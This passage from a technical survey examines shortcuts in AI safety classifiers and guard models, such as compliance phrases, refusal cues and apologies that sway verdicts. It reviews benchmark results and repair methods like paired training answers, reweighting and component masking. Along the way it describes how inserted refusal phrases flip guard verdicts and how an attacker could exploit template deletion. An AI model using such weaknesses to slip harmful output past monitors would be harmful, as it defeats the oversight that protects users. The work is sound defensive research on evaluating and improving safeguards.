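| StrongREJECT | 65 | 8 | 15 | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 18 | 30 | 85.5% | 69.6% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 73 | 0 | 77.9% | 0% |

JailbreakBench's accuracy of 85.5% is less than eight points above what rejecting every answer would score, and more than a third of the answers it flagged were failures. Its F1 score was 81.2% on JailbreakQR and almost 12 points lower on the set without refusals. JADES's F1 score fell by only about three points, from 92.5%. This is consistent with refusals being easy to classify and raising an evaluator's score, but the two sets also differ in their attacks, chatbots and share of successes.

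The results suggest that checking an answer's content piece by piece works better than asking for one verdict. JailbreakRadar also did worse than JADES and StrongREJECT. An answer can meet one of its criteria by expressing willingness to help, so a compliance template could satisfy that criterion by itself, though the answer must also add substance and stay relevant to the question. Mu did not test whether templates caused any of the errors.

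A classifier can also agree well with human labels overall and still do poorly in one cell. HarmBench agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of JailbreakQR, yet it accepted most of the restated requests in the GuidedBench test. This contrast is only suggestive, because Mu used the released classifier while Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same research team, as do JailMeter and JailMeter-Eva, so each evaluator may be built on the same assumptions as its team's dataset. JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which makes its lead on JailbreakQR more convincing. But neither dataset has benign prompts, so an evaluator could do well on both and still flag ordinary help as harmful.

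### Language models as safety judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models to judge which of two answers is safer. If these models label a test set, any shortcut they use becomes part of the labels treated as correct.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the tests described earlier with an apology as well as with an offer of help. They put the apology, which also said that the chatbot could not respond, in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. For six of the 11 judges, the table shows the preference between an answer and the same answer with the apology, and the change in one chatbot's win rate against another when all of the first chatbot's answers began with the apology.

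| Judge | Agreement with human annotators | Net preference for the apologetic copy (points) | Change in a chatbot's win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |

Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy, with a net preference (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) of 39 to 97 points. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared different answers, presumably because the answers really differed. Still, a chatbot could gain up to 15 points just by apologising more.

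Agreement with human annotators was a poor guide to whether a judge ignored the apology. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often but strongly favoured the copies containing an apology. The apology barely affected Command R Plus's judgments, but that model tied for the lowest agreement. If most of the safe answers contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by detecting apologies.

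Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tried juries of models that decide by majority vote. One jury had the larger model from each of five families, and another had the smaller ones. The third had Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their robustness, their agreement with people and biases that might cancel out. The juries agreed with the annotators on 70% or 71% of comparisons, about as often as the best single judges. The third jury was the most robust and reduced the effects considerably, but it was still affected by apologies and the order of the answers. The size of this improvement is hard to state because the results appear only in charts.

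The choice of jurors may explain part of the remaining effect. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B tend to favour opposite positions when they compare different answers, so their position biases can offset each other. But both favour apologies, and together they form a majority of the three jurors.

All 11 judges date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures may not hold for current models. The agent-safety tests by Demirkiran and Ernstberger used newer judges, but on a different task. Mu used a recent Qwen model as a judge but did not insert any phrases.

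### Withholding the answer

A tester can also find out what a classifier uses by removing part of its input. If the classifier does almost as well without the chatbot's answer, it must be getting most of its information from the prompt.

Mishra and colleagues compared five classifiers on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the answer, before and after fine-tuning them on labelled prompt-answer pairs. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of harmful pairs in the test set.

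| Classifier | Original, prompt only | Original, with answer | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

After fine-tuning, four of the classifiers got more than half of their full score from the prompt alone. The prompt is informative because some requests are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer. Only 509 of the 6,000 prompts in the full corpus drew one from any of the seven chatbots. But the prompt can't show which chatbot complied. At thresholds chosen for prompts alone, more than half of the interactions these four classifiers flagged were safe.

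Llama Guard depended almost entirely on the answer. It scored 0.052 on the prompts alone, but the prompts were informative, since the other classifiers scored at least 0.379 on the same ones. Llama Guard may have relied on answers during fine-tuning, or it may have reacted badly to a missing answer. At the threshold set for full answers, it flagged nearly every pair when the answer was absent. Mishra and colleagues therefore chose a separate threshold for the prompt-only results in their main comparison, to avoid mixing a loss of information with a shift in the scores.

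The comparison shows how much a classifier relies on the answer, but not which part of the answer it uses. Llama Guard's large gain could come from harmful instructions, from signs of compliance or from both. These are hard to separate because the labels define harm in terms of compliance.

Two more versions of the input would help, though the study tried neither. Testing the classifier on the answer alone would show how well it performs without the request. Testing it on the prompt and answer, with any compliance template removed from the answer, would show how much of the gain depended on the template. The tester should score each version by cell, because removing the template could reduce false alarms on recipes and increase misses on phishing scams without changing the overall score.

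## Repairs and how well they hold

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on a compliance template can add training examples that contradict the shortcut, give such examples more weight, or remove the parts of the trained network that produce it. No published study appears to have tried any of these repairs on compliance templates. The evidence comes from work on refusal cues, a guard model that judged the prompt instead of the answer, and tasks outside safety, so any claim about templates here is an inference.

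### Adding answers to the missing cells

The Aegis2 dataset began with too few refusals because its first answers came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open model that complied with many harmful prompts. To add refusals, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (*Aegis2.0*, 2025) instructed Gemma-2-27B to avoid engaging with harmful prompts. It could use the strategies mentioned earlier, such as offering other help, or give educational background. These 5,200 added answers make up 30% of the dataset's 17,368 prompt-answer pairs.

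Most of these answers fall in the cell for harmless refusals of harmful prompts. Those that offer other help or background resemble harmless compliance, so they might also weaken the classifier's association between a helpful tone and harm. But they all respond to harmful prompts, while a classifier that relies on a compliance template would raise most of its false alarms on ordinary requests.

Adding the 5,200 answers had mixed results. It raised the guard's F1 score for answers from 84.7% to 88.3% on XSTest, but lowered it from 77.1% to 75.7% on WildGuardTest and from 87.6% to 86.6% on the dataset's own test set. Correcting the labels helped far more. The human annotators had judged whole conversations, so a proper refusal of a harmful prompt could be labelled unsafe. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced these labels with the majority vote of three language models that judged the answer itself,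 F1 rose from 51.1% to 75.3% on WildGuardTest and from 52.1% to 78.9% on XSTest. A developer should therefore check that existing answers are labelled correctly before generating new ones.

In tests by Feng and colleagues, refusal cues barely affected the two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Nobody has retrained either guard without the 5,200 added safe answers to see whether those answers are the reason. Gemma wrote all of them and Mistral wrote most of the others, so a classifier could learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign of safety.

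The Qwen Team filled a different gap, the lack of benign prompts that look harmful, by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones that have similar wording, such as one about a bomb and one about a cake. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a prompt classifier, extends the idea to a whole safety policy. Each harmful subcategory has an equally large set of benign prompts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary and change only the intent, so a word such as "malware" appears under both labels.

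Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones does not necessarily help a classifier judge answers. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb but begins a cake recipe with "Sure, here is", the template appears only in the harmless answer. If an uncensored model begins both answers that way, the template appears under both labels, but the classifier can still tell the answers apart by their prompts.

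An older method uses the classifier's errors to choose what to add. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on chatbots, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to judge whether an attack had worked. The researchers used hand-written patterns to generate varied answers to every harmful request, and had GPT-4 label them. Answers on which the current classifier disagreed with GPT-4 went into the training pool. The researchers then retrained the classifier from the original Llama 2 chat model and repeated the cycle.

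This method adds examples to whichever cell the classifier gets wrong, as long as the patterns produce answers for that cell and GPT-4 labels them correctly. If GPT-4 also labeled harmless answers as harmful because they contained "Sure, here is", its labels would match the classifier's and those answers would never enter the pool. All of HarmBench's requests are harmful, so the method also could not add examples of ordinary help with benign requests.

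### Pairing answers to the same prompt

HaloGuard 2.0 is the fullest published example of repairing a response classifier with new data. It scores every token of an answer, and its training labels mark every token from the start of the harm onwards as unsafe. In the first training set, only 2.2% of the unsafe answers had any safe text before the harm. In the rest, every token was labelled unsafe, including the first, when the guard's input was almost entirely the prompt. The guard could therefore reduce its loss efficiently by predicting the label from the prompt.

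In HaloGuard's data, compliance was a fairly weak clue that an answer was unsafe. Of the 478,532 answers, 144,721 were unsafe and 94,455 were refusals, which were all safe by definition. If we count partial refusals as compliance, 38% of the compliant answers were unsafe, and the likelihood ratio for compliance was about 1.4. The ratio is 5.6 for answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, though part of the gap arises because HaloGuard's data also covers benign prompts. The guard still learned a shortcut, but it was based on the prompt rather than on compliance.

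Lenin and colleagues had used several models to write this first set, so that the guard would not learn one model's style. Safety-trained models wrote the refusals, partial compliance and hedged answers, and models with reduced safety training wrote the harmful ones. This adds variety within each label, but authorship still differs between labels.

They built the second training set from the first guard's mistakes. They collected errors from their own development data and six public benchmarks, and discarded those caused by wrong benchmark labels or a different safety policy. In a sample of 3,107 errors from an intermediate model, about two-thirds were the model's own fault. They sorted the real errors into types, such as reacting to the prompt or to an innocent use of "crack", and generated new answers of each type under four rules:

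- Every safe answer has an unsafe twin that responds to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length.
- The same model writes both twins.
- About half of the unsafe answers begin with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The team generated the safe and harmful parts separately, so it knows exactly where the harm starts.
- An independent judge checks both labels.

The second set has 106,043 answers, about half of them unsafe. It includes two kinds of answers that guard datasets often lack: harmless answers, other than plain refusals, to harmful prompts, and answers that refuse but then provide the harmful content. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the first guard on this set alone, then averaged the two guards' weights. The table compares the first guard with the averaged one, in percent.

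| Benchmark | False-positive rate, before | After | Harmful answers missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5 | 17.7 | 31.2 | 21.1 |
| BeaverTails | 26.0 | 18.3 | 32.5 | 19.4 |
| XSTest | 14.1 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| Aegis2 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 7.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1 | 4.9 | 28.7 | 30.1 |

The average F1 score rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. The gain on WildGuardTest came entirely from fewer false alarms, since the number of harmful answers the guard missed rose slightly. False alarms hardly changed on Aegis2. In a version for 17 languages, the same procedure worked mainly by reducing misses, which fell by 76%.

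These figures probably overstate how well the repair would work on new data. The team chose the flagging thresholds on the six benchmarks, although the result was still 83.3% when they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. A harder problem is that they also used the benchmarks' errors as starting points for the new training answers. They blocked exact copies and near-duplicates of the test answers, but the repair still targeted the kinds of error these benchmarks contain.

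Without averaging, the new data did not improve the score. In an earlier round, the guard trained on the second set alone scored 69.1%, and a guard trained from scratch on both sets scored 70.7%, both below the first guard's 72.8%. Lenin and colleagues explain that the second guard's scores were too compressed for one threshold to separate the labels well. Averaging restored the scale of the scores but undid part of the repair. In that round, the equal average detected 47.6% of harm that began partway through an answer, while the second guard alone detected 72.6%. The report gives no score for the released guard on the 332 matched pairs that had revealed the problem.

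A developer could adapt the twins to compliance templates by writing each twin with and without the template. Each prompt would then have four answers, and neither the prompt nor the template would predict the label. The developer would still need to include ordinary recipes and emails that open with templates, because twins that respond to harmful prompts don't teach a guard how to treat routine help.

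### Balancing the phrase and the label together

If every cell already has some examples, the developer can reweight or drop examples until the template is equally common in harmful and harmless answers. This requires knowing whether each training answer is harmful and whether it contains the template, which a short program can check by searching for the phrase. As the weighted version of Case B showed, the developer should also record whether each answer is a refusal, because otherwise balancing may teach the classifier to treat a missing template as a sign of harm.

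Whether balancing the groups works depends on the method. Hill and colleagues found that upsampling and upweighting small groups both caused accuracy in the worst group to collapse during training on CelebA and CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues had seen the same collapse when they used these methods to balance only the labels. Upweighting the groups also failed on MultiNLI. Dropping examples from the larger groups avoided the collapse and did well even on Waterbirds, where dropping examples to balance the labels had removed too many of the rare pictures.

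On MultiNLI, the dataset closest to the template problem, accuracy in the worst group fell as the groups used for retraining approached equal size. A developer should therefore try several proportions, rather than assume equal groups are best, and compare the results for each cell.

Deleting the template from every training answer makes balancing unnecessary. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of repair methods, treats removing an unwanted feature and adding samples to balance it as separate strategies. In photographs, someone has to mark where the feature is before it can be removed, but a program can delete a stock opening from text. The classifier would then never learn what the template means, and its reaction to templates in live traffic would be unpredictable unless the service deleted them there too. An attacker might exploit that deletion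 by putting harmful content in the opening sentence.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, described earlier, keeps the network's internal features and fits a new final layer to labelled answers set aside from training. Deep feature reweighting is a version that uses equal numbers of these answers from every group. (It is usually abbreviated DFR, but is unrelated to the detection failure rate.) The developer needs template labels only for this smaller set, and fitting one layer takes little compute.

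Retraining the last layer helps mainly when the retraining data is better balanced than the original training data. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones in both sets. When the retraining data was better balanced, the result was close to that of full training on data with the same balance, most clearly on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, when both sets were equally imbalanced, ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining.

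HaloGuard 2.0 would be easy to retrain in this way because its final layer has only about 2,000 weights and outputs only a harm score. A guard that writes its verdict as a word uses its final layer for its whole vocabulary, so the developer would probably fit a small separate classifier to the guard's internal state instead. Both methods require that the network has already learned to recognise harmful content. Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory of when networks learn such core features alongside spurious ones.

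A related method, automatic feature reweighting, doesn't require template labels. It gives each answer a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original classifier gave to the correct label and γ is a setting the developer chooses. It also corrects for the number of answers under each label. In Case B, a classifier that had learned only the template would give the correct label a probability of 8% for a harmless templated recipe and 92% for a templated phishing scam. With γ set to 3, the recipe would count about 12 times as much as the scam, which nearly cancels the 12-to-1 imbalance between the two groups. But a mislabelled answer also has a low p, so the method would give extra weight to labelling errors, which are common in guard data.

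None of these weighting schemes can fill an empty cell, because it contains no examples to weight. Last-layer retraining makes an empty cell easier to fill. If the original data has no templated harmless answers, the developer can collect them for the retraining set alone, provided that the network's internal features already distinguish recipes from scams.

### Switching off the parts that carry the shortcut

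Feng and colleagues repaired trained guards directly, using a method called sparse complementary masking. It searches for the attention heads and neurons that make a refusal cue change the verdict, and then removes them. The procedure for guards that output a verdict without reasoning is as follows:

1. Insert refusal cues at the start of harmful training answers, and collect 300 cases in which the verdict flips from harmful to unharmful. Add 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliances, with the guard's usual outputs.
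2. Freeze the guard's weights and give every attention head and neuron a gate, which is either 1 or 0.
3. Run two versions of the guard. The retained branch uses the gates as they are, and the complementary branch uses their opposites, so each gated component is active in exactly one branch.
4. Adjust the gates so that the retained branch reproduces the usual outputs on the 150 ordinary answers, while the complementary branch reproduces the mistaken verdicts on the 300 edited ones.
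5. Permanently set to zero the components that ended up in the complementary branch.

The gates minimise the loss

L = 10 × L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 × L_sparse

where M is the set of gates. The first term keeps the components needed for normal work in the retained branch. The second pulls the components that produce the error into the other branch, and the third penalises putting many components there. A gate that is only ever 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training adjusts an underlying number and opens the gate when a smooth function of that number exceeds 0.5.

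The two GuardReasoner models generate their reasoning before the verdict, so comparing an answer with and without a cue would mix the shortcut's effect with other differences in the reasoning. Feng and colleagues therefore used two cues on the same answer for these models, one that left the correct verdict in place and one that changed it.

Mean DFR for cues at the start of an answer fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardTest, and mean F1 fell by only 0.3 points. The next table gives the results for each guard. The counts of detections and false alarms were calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

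| Guard model | DFR (%), before → after | Harmful answers caught, of 282 | False alarms, of 1,406 | Heads and neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 → 2.9 | 190 → 203 | 29 → 47 | 8.6% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 → 11.7 | 209 → 216 | 42 → 70 | 2.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 → 8.5 | 213 → 220 | 42 → 44 | 4.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 → 0.4 | 181 → 218 | 79 → 168 | 1.6% |
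| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 → 0.4 | 176 → 218 | 37 → 90 | 1.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 → 0.4 | 216 → 207 | 68 → 75 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 → 0.0 | 229 → 232 | 69 → 72 | 0.7% |

The repair left the F1 score stable but changed the mix of errors. All seven guards raised more false alarms. Together they caught 100 more harmful answers but wrongly flagged 200 more harmless ones, raising the average false-positive rate from 3.7% to 5.8%. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, precision at those averages would fall from about 16% to 12%.

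Part of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift towards "harmful". After the repair, refusal cues changed 0.4% of the Llama Guard models' verdicts, whereas unrelated sentences had changed more than 4% before it, so the repair seems to have made these verdicts harder to change by any insertion. One could check this by lowering the original guard's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the repaired one, then comparing their DFRs. Feng and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the effect of unrelated sentences after the repair.

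The repair transferred well to new positions and datasets. The gates were fitted only to cues at the start of answers, but mean DFR for cues at the end also fell, from 12.2% to 2.8%. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the fitting, DFR at the start fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The guards also remained good at recognising real refusals, and their F1 on that task changed by at most 2.1 points. But the tests after the repair used the same three phrases as the fitting, so it is unknown whether the guards would resist differently worded refusals.

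GuardReasoner had the largest remaining errors on all three datasets. For the 1B model, the DFR for cues at the end of WildGuardTest answers rose from 5.3% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that a refusal cue can influence a written chain of reasoning at many points, and a small set of components may not capture that influence. Feng and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The choice of components to remove also matters. Removing only neurons from WildGuard cut DFR to zero, but F1 dropped from 75.9% to 41.6%, and the guard caught just 30% of harmful answers. With so few correct detections for a refusal cue to undo, the guard's DFR looks better than it is. Removing only attention heads kept F1 at 76.5% but left DFR at 16.0%. The combined version removed 0.5% of the heads and 8.6% of the neurons.

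To adapt the method to compliance templates, a developer would collect harmless answers that the guard starts to flag when a template is added. At the invented flip rate of 3.8% used earlier, finding 300 would take about 7,900 harmless answers. The ordinary examples would have to include harmful compliances, so that the repair did not also remove components that recognise harm. The developer could instead add the 300 edited answers to the training data with the correct label, which would supply the missing combination of a compliance template and a harmless answer. No published comparison shows which works better.

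### Whether removing one shortcut exposes another

A common objection is that removing one shortcut makes a classifier rely more on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the Whac-a-Mole effect. The shrinking gradients described earlier suggest how this could happen. Once the template no longer predicts the label, the classifier again makes large errors on the answers the template explained, and training reduces those errors with whatever is easiest to learn. In Case B, that could be the refusal cue, since "every answer that does not refuse is harmful" is right 95% of the time.

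In the safety portion of the RewardBench2 benchmark, Ravuru and Srivastava found 61 surface patterns that predicted which answer people preferred. Besides refusal phrases, the strongest included digits in the answer and eight or more line breaks, both of which predicted rejection with odds ratios of about 2. A guard trained on similar data might rely on these features once stock phrases no longer helped it predict the labels. Lenin and colleagues saw a similar shift when their early corrections led the guard to rely on topics or on a particular model's writing style.

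Although the objection is a good reason to test widely, it does little to justify leaving a known shortcut in place. A classifier that falls back on a feature with an odds ratio of 2 will usually make fewer errors than one that relies on a feature with an odds ratio of 63, as in Case B. The classifier may also recover some of the lost accuracy by making better use of the content. No study has measured several shortcuts in the same guard model before and after a repair, so it is unknown how often guard models switch from one shortcut to another.

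No repair can completely rule out shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that a classifier depends only on the core content if its verdict stays the same under a complete set of edits to the irrelevant features, but a developer can only test the edits someone has thought of. An algorithm can't find every shortcut from the training data alone either, because two explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. Someone therefore has to judge which features are irrelevant, for example that "Sure, here is" is and that a list of chemical quantities may not be.

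### Tests to repeat after a repair

Each repair can lower the flip rate for the repaired phrase but cause new errors elsewhere. The developer should therefore rerun the data audit if the training data has changed, then test the classifier for the following side effects.

| Possible side effect | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier ignores only the phrases used in the repair | Insert and delete templates kept back for the final test, at the start and end of answers | They cause more flips than unrelated sentences |
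| The classifier has become stricter or looser in general | Compare it with the original at the same false-positive rate | Its advantage disappears |
| A missing template now counts as harm | Delete templates from harmless answers | Verdicts change to harmful |
| Refusal cues have gained influence | Insert refusals into harmful answers | DFR rises |
| The classifier judges the prompt | Score a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt | It flags both or neither |
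| Style or layout has replaced the template | Paraphrase answers and turn lists into paragraphs | Verdicts change although the content has not |
| The classifier needed the template to detect harm | Measure recall on harmful answers with and without it | Recall falls in either cell |

Masking and weight averaging can both shift all of a guard's scores. After either one, the developer should choose a new threshold before measuring anything else, and it is especially important to compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate. The test answers should not come from the sources that supplied the errors behind the repair or the data used to set the threshold. At least one test set should have the same proportions as ordinary traffic, where even a small rise in the false-positive rate affects the most users.
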